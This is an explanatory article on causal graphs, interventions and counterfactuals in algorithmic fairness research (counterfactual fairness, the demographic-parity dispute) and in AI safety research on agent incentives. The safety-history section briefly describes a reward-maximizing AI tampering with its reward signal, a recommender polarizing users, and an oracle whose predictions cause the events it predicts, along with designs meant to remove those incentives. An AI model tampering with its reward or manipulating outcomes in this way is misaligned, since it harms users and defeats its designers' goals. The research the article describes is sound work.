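# Causal models in AI fairness research and AI safety research

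## Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal model is a mathematical description of which things affect which others. From 2017 on, researchers studying algorithmic discrimination used causal models to say when a decision discriminates. From 2019 on, AI safety researchers, several of them at the AI company DeepMind, used the same kind of model to say what an AI system has an incentive to find out, respond to or control. Both groups took their definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is less clear whether this common language led them to learn from each other or whether they worked separately.

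Fairness researchers study algorithms that help decide things like who gets a loan, what a driver pays for insurance or where police patrol. They try to determine when such a decision wrongly depends on a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, and what to do when the training data reflect past discrimination.

Safety researchers study how to build AI systems that do what their designers want without causing harm. Much of their causal work concerns incentives. For example, an algorithm that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks might do well by polarizing its users, because polarized users click more predictably. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) address both fairness and safety by asking whether the best policy for a given objective will depend on a sensitive attribute or seek to influence an important variable.

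### Graphs and equations

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, without loops. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from Pearl. A burglar and an earthquake each have an arrow to an alarm, and the alarm has an arrow to a phone call from the security company. No arrow runs from the burglar to the phone call, because the burglar causes the call only by setting off the alarm.

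The missing arrows in a causal graph express most of its assumptions. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that an arrow only allows for an effect, which may be tiny, whereas leaving an arrow out assumes there is no direct effect at all.

A graph does not specify how large the effects are. For that one needs a structural causal model, which is a causal graph plus a function for each variable and a probability distribution over the unmodeled background factors. Take an invented school system in which A is a student's group membership (0 or 1), Q is the resources of the student's school and Y is the student's grade:

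Q = 2A + u

Y = Q + v

The graph is A → Q → Y. The background factor u covers everything besides group membership that affects a school's resources, such as local taxes or a generous donor, and v covers everything besides resources that affects the grade. On average, group 1's schools have 2 more units of resources, and each unit raises the grade by one point. Suppose that A, u and v are independent of one another.

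Each of these equations describes causation in only one direction. In Pearl's example, a disease x produces a symptom y, with y = βx + u. This can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom produced the disease. So it is better to read each equation like an assignment in a computer program, where the variable on the left gets its value from the expression on the right.

Both fields start from nearly the same definition of a causal model. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) follow Pearl in defining it as background variables, observable variables and a set of functions. Everitt and colleagues (2021) also take these three parts from Pearl, but require the background variables to be independent of one another. If u and v were correlated, something outside the graph would probably be affecting both resources and grades. In *Causal Inference*,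 Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note that the term "structural causal model" only sometimes includes the independence requirement, so it's worth checking which version a given paper uses.

### Which variables carry information about which others

Three arrangements of arrows determine how information passes through a graph.

| Arrangement | Arrows | Before anyone observes M | After someone observes M |
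|---|---|---|---|
| M is a mediator | X → M → Y | X carries information about Y | X carries none |
| M is a common cause | X ← M → Y | X carries information about Y | X carries none |
| M is a collider | X → M ← Y | X carries no information about Y | X carries information about Y |

A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another, such as Q in the school example. Someone who knows only a student's group A can predict the grade Y a little better than chance, but learning A does not improve the prediction for someone who already knows Q, because Y = Q + v and v is independent of A.

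A common cause can make two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. In Wang and colleagues' example of a job-training program, motivated people are more likely to enroll and more likely to find work whether or not they enroll, so enrollment would correlate with employment even if nobody learned anything from the program.

Unlike chains and forks, a collider, which is a common effect of two variables, can make those variables dependent when it is observed. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but both can set off an alarm. Once the alarm has gone off, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. In a simpler example from Pearl, two coin flips are independent, but once we know that at least one came up tails, learning that one coin shows heads tells us that the other shows tails.

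Controlling for a collider can bias an estimate of discrimination. *Causal Inference in Statistics: A Primer* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives the example of a company that may discriminate by gender in hiring. Gender also affects qualifications, which affect hiring, so an analyst might compare equally qualified men and women. If family income affects both qualifications and, through connections, hiring, then qualifications are a collider, a common effect of gender and income. Equally qualified men and women will then tend to come from different income levels. For instance, if women face more obstacles to a degree, women with degrees will tend to come from richer families than men with degrees, and their connections could hide real discrimination against them.

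D-separation is the rule that puts these patterns together for a graph of any size. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of observed variables Z blocks a path if either of two things holds:

- The path contains a mediator or a common cause that is in Z.
- The path contains a collider such that neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in Z.

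If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them, and X gives no further information about Y once Z is known, whatever functions the model uses. The clause about variables downstream of a collider covers cases like the phone call. Learning that the security company called makes burglaries and earthquakes dependent, almost as strongly as learning that the alarm went off does.

An open path allows two variables to be related but doesn't guarantee it, because effects can cancel. Suppose teachers in the school example also marked down students from group 1 by 2 points, so that Y = Q − 2A + v. Substituting for Q gives Y = u + v. Group membership now affects the grade along two paths, but the effects cancel, so both groups have the same distribution of grades. Safety researchers add nodes for an agent's decisions and utilities to the graph, then use d-separation to work out which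 observations could be useful to the agent.

### Seeing and doing

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside the model. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into X.

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between intervening and observing with the barometer on an espresso machine. A reading of zero is good evidence that the boiler has no pressure, but breaking the barometer so that it points to zero does not change the pressure. In the school example, do(Q = 5) gives every school the same resources, and the grade becomes 5 + v for both groups. Setting everybody's grade with do(Y = 5) would not change the schools.

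An intervention is also assumed to leave the other equations unchanged. Wang and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail, for example when giving patients a treatment also changes how doctors measure the outcome.

In the school example as it stands, seeing and doing give the same answer. Group 1 has 2 more units of resources on average, and switching everyone from group 0 to group 1 would raise average resources by 2. A common cause breaks this agreement. Say the groups are speakers of two languages, and the region R where a child grows up (0 or 1, with half the children in each) affects both which language the child speaks and how much money the schools have. In region 1, 80 percent of children belong to group 1. In region 0, 20 percent do. The equation for resources is now

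Q = 2A + 5R + u

Four fifths of group 1 live in the region with the bonus of 5, so the bonus adds 4 on average to that group's resources. It adds 1 on average for group 0. The observed gap between the groups is therefore 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, while the effect of do(A = 1) compared with do(A = 0) is still 2. If the regional effect were negative (−5R), the observed gap would be 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, and group 1 would look worse off even though membership in it increases resources.

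An analyst who knows R can recover the right answer by comparing the groups within each region and then weighting the regions by their share of the whole population:

P(q | do(a)) = Σ P(q | a, r) P(r), summing over r

Ordinary conditioning on A uses P(r | a) as the weights, which produced the extra 3 units. The correction works if no adjusted variable is an effect of A and the adjusted variables together block every path that starts with an arrow into A. Pearl calls this the back-door criterion. Adjusting for a mediator or a collider can make the answer worse.

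Such reversals can occur with ordinary numbers. In a table that Pearl, Glymour and Jewell analyze, about 77 percent of women and 25 percent of men take a drug, and women recover less often than men whether or not they take it. Overall, 78 percent of the people who took the drug recovered, compared with 83 percent of those who did not. If everyone took the drug, 83 percent would recover, and the table implies that about 78 percent would recover if nobody did. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by about 5 percentage points, although the raw comparison makes it appear to lower the rate by about the same amount.

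### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had for the same individual if another variable had been different. For example, in the simple school model without regions, we can ask what school and grade a student with A = 0, Q = 3 and a grade of 4 would have had if the student had belonged to group 1. The calculation has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

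1. Infer the background factors from what happened. Since 3 = 2 × 0 + u, u must be 3. Since 4 = 3 + v, v must be 1.
2. Change the variable: set A to 1.
3. Recompute everything downstream with the same background factors. Q = 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, and Y = 5 + 1 = 6.

The first step distinguishes this from an intervention on the population. If u averages 1 across all students, then do(A = 1) produces average resources of 3. For this student the answer is 5, because the student's school was evidently well funded for reasons unrelated to group membership, and those reasons remain unchanged.

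The evidence often does not determine the background factors. Someone who knows only that A = 0 and Y = 4 can conclude only that u + v = 4. The counterfactual grade is still 6, but the counterfactual resources are u + 2, and because u is unknown, the model can give only a probability for each possible value.

Wang and colleagues repeat an example in which an interventional question and a counterfactual question have very different answers. Somebody offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing heads instead of tails has no effect on expected winnings, so the interventional effect is zero. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

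Experiments cannot answer every causal question. Suppose that in a trial, half the treated patients die and half the untreated patients die. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have lived. Both models predict the same result for every trial, however large, but they disagree about every patient. Pearl explains that nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment. Kaddour and colleagues describe seeing, doing and imagining as rungs of a ladder, where answers at a lower rung generally don't settle questions at a higher one. Fairness researchers defined counterfactual fairness at the top rung, imagining. It requires that a decision about a person would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different.

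### Where the graph comes from

A causal graph is an assumption, and data alone rarely determine which graph is correct. The graph A → Q → Y, in which group membership affects school resources and resources affect grades, implies that group membership carries no information about grades among students whose schools have equal resources. The graph A ← Q → Y, in which resources determine group membership, implies the same thing. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent, and no test of independence on observational data can distinguish them, however large the sample. People would reject the second graph here because they know something about schools that isn't in the dataset. Pearl's general principle is that every causal conclusion drawn from observational data depends on some causal assumption that the data cannot test. More data does not make the conclusion less sensitive to that assumption.

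Data can still show that a graph is wrong. If the two groups get different grades at equally funded schools, then A → Q → Y is missing something, perhaps a direct arrow from A to Y. Extra assumptions about the shape of the functions can sometimes distinguish between equivalent graphs. Programs that search for a graph usually rely on the assumption that effects do not cancel the way they did in the example of marked-down grades above.

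Experiments can settle more than observational data, but they are not always possible. Nobody can randomly assign a person's race, for example. Experiments also cannot determine the equations on which counterfactuals depend. Kusner and colleagues call these equations "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. They advise treating a model that passes the available tests as a conjecture, to be revised if, for example, someone measures a previously hidden variable and the model does not fit.

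## How causal methods reached fairness and safety research, 2016–2019

Pearl published the rule of d-separation in 1988, the back-door criterion in 1993 and the do-calculus, a full set of rules for calculating with interventions, in 1995. Machine learning researchers adopted the graphs from this work as a compact way to represent probabilities but, as Schölkopf (2019) recalls in *Causality for Machine Learning*, largely ignored the idea that the arrows stood for causes.

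Bernhard Schölkopf, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, spent much of the 2010s trying to interest machine learning researchers in causality. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, presented at the leading machine learning conference ICML in 2012, Schölkopf, Dominik Janzing and colleagues wrote that they hoped to raise their audience's interest in causal inference. In 2017 he published a textbook, *Elements of Causal Inference*, with Jonas Peters and Janzing. He also gave talks at conferences and company labs, and he names DeepMind as a lab that became interested in causality. NIPS, another leading conference (since renamed NeurIPS), hosted causality workshops in 2016 and 2017, titled *What If?* and *From "What If?" to "What Next?"*.

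Schölkopf argued that machine learning works well when new data resemble the training data and often fails when they don't. A vision system that has seen cows only in fields may fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Another example is a web shop that suggests a laptop to someone searching for a laptop rucksack. The two purchases are correlated, but people buy the rucksack because they have the laptop. A recommendation is an intervention, so the shop needs to know which purchase causes the other, and correlation can't show this because it is symmetric.

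Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, placed the deep learning of the time on the lowest rung of his causal ladder, "seeing", alongside ordinary curve-fitting. He argued that better training objectives would not help as long as the system only optimized some property of the observed data. For instance, a shop can't predict from sales records alone what would happen if it doubled its prices, because past price rises probably happened under different circumstances. He proposed an "inference engine" that takes a causal graph, a question and some data. It returns a formula, an estimate and a measure of how well the data fit the graph, or reports that the question can't be answered under the graph's assumptions. He thought such tools could handle questions like whether hiring records can prove an employer guilty of sex discrimination.

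Most of the seven accomplishments Pearl listed, such as correcting for common causes and handling missing data, start from a graph that a person supplies. The seventh, causal discovery, searches for causal models that fit the data, but machines still mostly could not build such models from raw observations such as images. Late in 2019 Schölkopf wrote that some of the ideas were entering the mainstream, especially the view that causal models are more robust, while generalization from one problem to another remained a hard open problem. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) add that most work on causality assumes somebody has already picked out the variables, whereas an image comes as pixels, with no variables picked out.

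Fairness and safety researchers could largely avoid this last obstacle. A dataset of loan applicants has columns for sex, age and savings, and people who design a training setup know its main parts, so both groups could draw their graphs by hand.

### The conflict of 2016

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, was biased against Black people. The same year a White House report called for "equal opportunity by design". Researchers already had several statistical tests for bias, but soon found that a tool could not pass all of them at once.

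Two of the tests sound like minimum standards. Equalized odds, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, requires an algorithm to have the same error rates in each group. Predictive parity requires that people the algorithm flags as high-risk be equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they belong to.

Suppose an algorithm flags 80 percent of the people who will reoffend and 20 percent of those who won't, in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. The first group has 1,000 people, of whom 500 will reoffend. The algorithm flags 400 of these and 100 of the others, so 80 percent of the people it flags reoffend. The second group also has 1,000 people, but only 200 will reoffend. The algorithm flags 160 of these and 160 of the others, so only half of the people it flags reoffend. The designer could raise this share to 80 percent by flagging only 40 of the 800 people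 in the second group who won't reoffend. But then the algorithm would flag 5 percent of the people who won't reoffend in the second group and 20 percent in the first, so it would no longer satisfy equalized odds.

In September and October 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that no algorithm can meet both kinds of requirement when the groups have different base rates (here 50 and 20 percent), unless it predicts perfectly.

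Hardt, Price and Srebro constructed two scenarios that seem to call for different judgments but produce the same data, so no test that uses only the data can distinguish them. In the first, as Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues reconstruct it in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), the sensitive attribute affects a feature, and that feature alone determines how likely the outcome is. In the second, the attribute affects the outcome directly, and the feature is the sum of the attribute and a by-product of the outcome. The best predictor uses the feature in both scenarios. If the feature is a legitimate qualification, using it looks defensible in the first scenario, but in the second it means the predictor partly relies on group membership.

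Kilbertus and colleagues wrote that the field might appear to have reached an impasse. They proposed that researchers stop asking which statistical criterion is right and ask what they are willing to assume about how the data came about. Kusner and colleagues went further and said their approach made the conflict between criteria irrelevant. They argued that if a sensitive attribute affects the outcome, decisions should rest on the part of the outcome that it doesn't affect, and that this part has no base-rate gap between groups. This changes the target of the prediction but doesn't refute the theorem above, which still applies when a judge wants to know who will actually reoffend.

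Discrimination law gave fairness researchers another reason to think causally, since lawyers were already doing so. In 1996 an American appeals court wrote that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have taken the same action if the employee had been of a different race, sex or age and everything else had been the same. Pearl quoted the passage in his book *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009).

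### The fairness papers

Kusner and colleagues overstated the novelty of their work when they called it "the first explicitly causal approach to address fairness". Pearl's book had already used a causal graph to discuss a dispute over admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. By early 2017 several groups had used causal methods to look for discrimination in existing datasets, and Lu Zhang and Xintao Wu had proposed ways to remove it from the data before training. Kusner and colleagues contributed counterfactual fairness, a definition that applies to a prediction about an individual.

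Kusner and colleagues posted "Counterfactual Fairness" in March 2017. All four worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London and also held posts at universities such as Warwick and Surrey. Kilbertus and colleagues, mostly from Schölkopf's institute in Tübingen, posted their paper in June. Their group brought together researchers from causality and fairness. It included Schölkopf and Janzing, who were writing the causality textbook, and Hardt, by then at Berkeley, who had helped invent equalized odds. Both papers appeared at NIPS in December 2017, and each cites the other. Kusner and colleagues describe the two as independent work. The Turing group also had a second paper at the conference, on what to do when experts disagree about the causal model.

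Causal inference researchers published two more papers in early 2018 at AAAI, a general AI conference. Both build on a 2001 paper in which Pearl separated the direct effect of a cause from its effect through intermediate variables.

Nabi and Shpitser wrote *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017) at Johns Hopkins University. Shpitser had written with Pearl on which causal effects one can calculate from which data. Researchers had used path-specific effects, the parts of an effect that travel along chosen arrows in a causal graph, to study HIV patients and how much of a treatment's failure was due to patients not taking their pills. Nabi and Shpitser applied the same mathematics to hiring and to COMPAS, treating some paths from the sensitive attribute to the outcome as discriminatory.

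*Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) traces the idea of splitting up effects to the path analysis that Sewall Wright developed in the 1920s. Zhang and Bareinboim were at Purdue University, and Bareinboim was another of Pearl's co-authors. Path analysis became popular among social scientists in the 1960s, but mostly in forms that assumed a particular shape for the equations, such as straight lines. Pearl's 2001 definitions removed that restriction. Zhang and Bareinboim added a third component, for differences between groups that come from a common cause and not from any effect of the attribute. They had a first version of the paper ready in November 2017.

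In May 2018, Loftus, Russell and colleagues reviewed this work in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*. The approach had also reached DeepMind in London, where Silvia Chiappa posted a preprint in February 2018 that was published at AAAI in 2019 as *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*. She assessed fairness to individuals, as Kusner and colleagues had, and distinguished between causal paths, as Nabi and Shpitser had, using neural networks to estimate the background factors. At ICML 2019, Nabi and Shpitser, with Daniel Malinsky, moved from fair predictions to fair policies in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, and the Turing group did something similar in *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impacts*.

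### From decision analysis to AI safety

The safety researchers' graphs also come from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Ronald Howard worked out the value of information in 1966. In *Influence Diagrams* (1984), Howard and James Matheson described graphs that include nodes for a person's decisions and for the utility that results. Later authors also asked what it would be worth to control a variable, which Ross Shachter and David Heckerman described as the most one should pay a wizard to control it. Others worked out how to tell from the graph which observations a decision maker could safely ignore, mainly so that computers could find the best policy faster.

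The arrows in influence diagrams did not have to represent causes. In 1995 Heckerman and Shachter proposed a condition under which an influence diagram can support reasoning about interventions. They also criticized Pearl's notion of an intervention as sometimes unclear, and asked what it would mean to intervene on somebody's sex. Fairness researchers faced the same question two decades later. It is less of a problem for safety researchers, because many of the things they want to intervene on are parts of a machine, such as a reward signal.

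Since at least 2007, safety researchers had worried that a capable AI system trained to maximize a reward might interfere with the reward signal and neglect its task. Research on such problems often relied on philosophical argument or on mathematics built for one problem at a time. Tom Everitt studied reward interference during his doctorate at the Australian National University. He wrote about it with Marcus Hutter in 2016, and in 2017 he published a paper on learning from corrupted reward with Hutter and three others, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. In his 2018 thesis and a report with Hutter, Everitt tried to treat several kinds of tampering together with ordinary causal graphs. Unlike influence diagrams, these graphs don't show what an agent is trying to achieve, so he had to supplement them with separate theorems.

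Stuart Armstrong raised a second problem, which concerns AI systems that only answer questions. A trusted system that predicts a company's bankruptcy might cause it by frightening investors, and a system rewarded for accuracy would have a reason to make such predictions. In 2017 Armstrong proposed a design he called a counterfactual oracle, in which a coin flip decides whether people read the system's answer. The reward is always zero if they read it and depends on accuracy if nobody does, so the system is rewarded only for predicting what happens when its answer has no influence.

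Researchers at DeepMind combined these strands in 2019. Everitt, who had moved there, wrote *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* with Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Legg. They took Howard and Matheson's diagrams and required every arrow to be causal in Pearl's sense. Their examples included the Berkeley admissions case and Armstrong's oracle. Two companion papers came out that summer, one comparing proposals for safe AI and one on reward tampering. Everitt and Ryan Carey founded a working group on causal incentives in late 2020, according to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Carey worked.

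### What the two lines cite

The reference lists show how much the five main fairness papers (by Kusner, Kilbertus, Nabi, Zhang, Chiappa and their co-authors) and the first DeepMind paper on causal influence diagrams draw on the same earlier work.

| Source | Fairness papers that cite it | Does the DeepMind paper cite it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's *Causality* | All five | Yes |
| Hardt, Price and Srebro on equalized odds (2016) | All but Chiappa | No |
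| Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's law article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) | Zhang and Bareinboim | Yes |
| The original 1975 study of Berkeley admissions | Kilbertus and colleagues | Yes |
| Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* | None | Yes |
| Earlier work on AI safety | None | Yes |

Pearl's book is the only one of these works that all six papers cite. Among the fairness papers, only Chiappa's cites the 2017 textbook, so the textbook had less influence than its timing suggests. The DeepMind paper also cites six works on causal fairness, including those of Kusner, Kilbertus and Chiappa. Like Kilbertus's and Chiappa's papers, it takes the Berkeley case from Pearl, but it represents the university as an agent with an objective, which none of the fairness papers had done.

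## Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues distinguish an outcome Y, such as a student's grade, from the prediction Ŷ that an algorithm makes of it. Past discrimination may have affected Y, and the analyst can't undo that, but she can choose how to compute Ŷ. Let A be the sensitive attribute and X everything else she observes about a person. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for all values x, a, a′ and y,

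P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received if A had been a′. Both sides have the same facts after the bar, so they describe the same person. The analyst computes the right side by abduction, action and prediction, as before, then runs the predictor on the result. The formula compares probabilities because the evidence may not fully determine the background factors.

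In the school example (Q = 2A + u, Y = Q + v), a student with A = 0 and Q = 3 has u = 3. The predictor Ŷ = Q gives this student a 3 but would have given a 5 if the student had been in group 1, so it is unfair. The predictor Ŷ = u gives a 3 in both cases, so it is fair.

A fair predictor can still treat two people with the same X differently, because the definition compares each person only with the same person in the other group. Suppose a student from each group attends a school with Q = 3. The student from group 0 has u = 3 and the student from group 1 has u = 1, so Ŷ = u gives the student from group 0 a higher prediction.

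Requiring only that do(A = 0) and do(A = 1) produce the same average prediction would need fewer assumptions than counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues reject this condition because a predictor could satisfy it by discriminating strongly against half of the people and strongly in favor of the other half.

They also prove a lemma that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that A does not affect, directly or indirectly, because changing A then leaves all the predictor's inputs unchanged. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The predictor Ŷ = Q − 2A is counterfactually fair even though it uses A and also Q, which A affects. Switching a student to group 1 raises both Q and 2A by 2, so the prediction still equals u. Safety researchers later proved a theorem that relates the criterion to an agent's incentives.

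The lemma's guarantee depends on the causal graph being correct. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Zhang, Guo et al., 2023) gives an example in which race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects which car a person buys. An analyst who mistakenly draws the last arrow from car to salary will think that race doesn't affect the car, and will use the car to predict salary. Race then affects the prediction through the car.

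### Why leaving the attribute out does not help

The predictor Ŷ = Q does not use group membership A as an input, yet it is unfair because A affects Q. Removing the attribute from the inputs can even make a fair predictor unfair. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that predicts accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else.

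In an example with invented numbers, a driver's preference for red cars is X = 2A + U, where A is race (0 or 1) and U is aggressiveness, and the accident rate is Y = U. Suppose the two groups are equally large and U has a variance of 1. A linear regression on X alone then predicts X/2 plus a constant, so its predicted accident rate is 1 higher for a driver from group 1 than for an equally aggressive driver from group 0. A regression on both X and A gives Ŷ = X − 2A, which equals U and is fair, but it requires the insurer to know the driver's race.

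Adding the attribute works here only because race has no effect on accidents. In the school example, group membership affects grades through resources. A regression on Q and A there gives A a weight of zero and predicts from Q alone, which is unfair. Kusner and colleagues describe the same problem in predicting crime from arrest records. Because of segregation, race affects where people live, and neighborhoods with more police have more arrests, so an accurate prediction of arrests reproduces that effect.

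### Three ways to build a fair predictor

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a predictor, which need increasingly strong assumptions:

1. Use only observed variables that the attribute does not affect. The analyst needs to know which variables these are but needs no equations. Often there are few or none, since race and sex can affect almost anything in a person's record.
2. Assume hidden variables that influence the observed ones with some randomness, such as a student's knowledge. Estimate how likely each value of the hidden variable is for each person, and train the predictor on those estimates.
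3. Assume that each observed variable equals a function of its causes plus an error term. Subtract the function to recover the error term, and train the predictor on that. Calculating u = Q − 2A is an example.

They tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, college grades and scores on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They could not use the first method because they believed race and sex affected both college grades and LSAT scores. For the second, they assumed that knowledge, race and sex all affect college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades, and that knowledge is independent of race and sex. For the third, they predicted each student's college grades and LSAT score from race and sex, then used the differences between the actual and predicted values to predict first-year grades. They trained on 80 percent of the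 students and tested on the rest.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error on test students |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Race, sex, college grades, LSAT | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, second method | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, third method | Leftover parts of college grades and LSAT | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' root mean squared error, roughly the size of a typical prediction error, was 5 to 6 percent larger than the full predictor's. The third method did better than the second because its stronger assumptions let it extract more information from the scores.

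To check the unfair predictors, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the causal model with knowledge as an unobserved variable was true, and used it to simulate the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the full predictor's output, and the unaware predictor's output somewhat less. Changing sex hardly mattered, because sex barely affects the scores in the fitted model. The experiment therefore shows how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fair if the causal model is right, but doesn't test whether it is.

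### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity is a much simpler criterion than counterfactual fairness. It requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, and it needs no causal model. Many researchers consider it crude because it does not constrain how an algorithm treats individuals. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued that the two criteria are basically equivalent. Silva (2024), one of Kusner's co-authors, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that neither criterion implies the other.

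Rosenblatt and Witter first prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity if nothing in the model affects the sensitive attribute and the background factors are independent of it. In the school example, u is independent of group membership, so Ŷ = u has the same distribution in both groups. Silva accepts the result for the simplest case, and an appendix to the 2017 paper had already derived a version of it.

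The result fails if something affects both group membership and the outcome. In the earlier two-region version of the school example, Q = 2A + 5R + u. Group membership doesn't affect the region, so by the lemma Ŷ = 5R + u is counterfactually fair. But the average of Ŷ is 3 points higher for group 1, most of whom live in the region with better-funded schools. One could restore parity by treating region as a sensitive attribute too. Kusner and colleagues wrote that one should typically expect the causes of a sensitive attribute to count as sensitive. Silva now says that the definition never required this and that whether to treat them as sensitive is a value judgment for people to make.

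The other half of the equivalence, that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness, is much weaker. Suppose u is spread symmetrically around 1, and a perverse predictor gives u to students in group 0 and 2 − u to students in group 1. Both groups get the same distribution of predictions, so the predictor satisfies parity. But a student in group 0 with u = 3 gets a 3 and would have gotten −1 in group 1, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

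Rosenblatt and Witter prove that any predictor satisfying parity becomes counterfactually fair after a "trivial" modification, which is to declare the prediction itself the background factor. In this new causal model, the counterpart of the student with u = 3 is a student in group 1 with u = −1, who also gets a 3. The proof is valid, and they acknowledge that it lets the analyst choose the causal model. They also cite other researchers' result that parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is fixed. Silva objects that calling a number a background factor doesn't make it one.

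Silva also shows that a sensible predictor can satisfy parity and still be unfair. Adapted to the school example, his argument replaces u with two factors, u₀ and u₁, which represent how well funded the student's school would be for other reasons if the student were in group 0 or group 1, respectively. Suppose both are normally distributed with an average of 1 and the same spread. The predictor Ŷ = Q − 2A satisfies parity, and it gives our student a 3. If u₀ and u₁ are perfectly correlated, the student would also have gotten a 3 in group 1, as before. If the correlation is 0.5, the student would have gotten 2 on average, and if it is zero, 1. The predictor is therefore counterfactually fair only if the correlation is perfect, but no data or experiment can reveal the correlation because nobody observes both factors for the same student.

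Rosenblatt and Witter are right about the textbook setup, where their result gives an easy check. If predictions differ between groups, either the predictor is counterfactually unfair or the causal model is wrong. Silva is right that passing the check does little to show that a predictor is counterfactually fair, because many predictors satisfy demographic parity, and counterfactual fairness selects among them using causal assumptions that can't be fully tested.

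Rosenblatt and Witter also reran the law school experiment. They compared the fair predictors with two simple methods that take an ordinary prediction, find its percentile within the student's own group, and give the student the score at that percentile in the whole population. The simple methods had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, against 0.936 for the second of Kusner's methods and 0.908 for the third. The third method clearly violated parity, although the second did not. The third assumes that race and sex only shift scores up or down by fixed amounts, which evidently doesn't fit these data. Silva attributes the violation to the causal model, not to the definition of counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter's claim that their simple methods are more accurate is also too strong, since only the unconstrained predictor had a lower error than the third method.

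They also objected that Kusner's methods reshuffled the ordinary predictor's ranking of 40 randomly chosen Black men, while the simple methods preserved it. They think people will trust an algorithm more if it preserves the order within each group. Silva replied that nobody should expect predictors that use different information to agree when grades are this hard to predict. He ranked samples of 40 Black students by their real first-year grades, and the ordinary predictor's order matched that ranking poorly too, so it isn't obvious why a fair predictor should preserve the ordinary predictor's order.

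Silva takes more seriously the criticism that a fair predictor is designed to ignore part of what will happen. If the two groups in the school example are equally large and v averages zero, the best fair prediction of a grade is u + 1. Students from group 0 will on average score a point below their prediction, because their schools have fewer resources. A college that admits them on this basis may be setting some of them up to fail, and a bank may do the same to a business owner whose customers are prejudiced. Silva answers that institutions should share the burden of failure, for example through public funds for risky loans or easy transfers between university programs. He adds that the criterion only limits which information a prediction may use, and that an admissions office can still apply other rules afterward.

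### Prediction sets and language models

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) extends the criterion from single predictions to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers, such as a range of grades, that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The paper's method scores how badly each possible answer fits the person under every value of the sensitive attribute and combines the scores, for instance by averaging. It then includes all answers whose combined score is below a cutoff chosen using separate data. The set is the same whichever group the person belongs to, provided that one can recover the background factors exactly from the person's features and sensitive attribute.

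On the law school data, an ordinary 90 percent prediction range and its counterfactual version differed by about 40 percent of the span they jointly covered. The new method reduced this difference to zero and made the ranges 9 percent longer on average, while still containing the right answer 90 percent of the time. Ranges built around a retrained fair predictor were slightly shorter than the new method's, so its main advantage is that it requires no retraining, though it leaves the underlying prediction as unfair as before. When Guldogan and colleagues added noise to the counterfactuals, the difference rose to about 3 percent on the law school data and 11 percent when predicting professions from biographies.

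Researchers usually test language models for counterfactual fairness without a causal model. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a fair model as one whose output stays the same when two inputs differ only in the sensitive attribute. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) describes an audit of this kind, which attaches eight combinations of age, gender and nationality to otherwise identical requests for advice.

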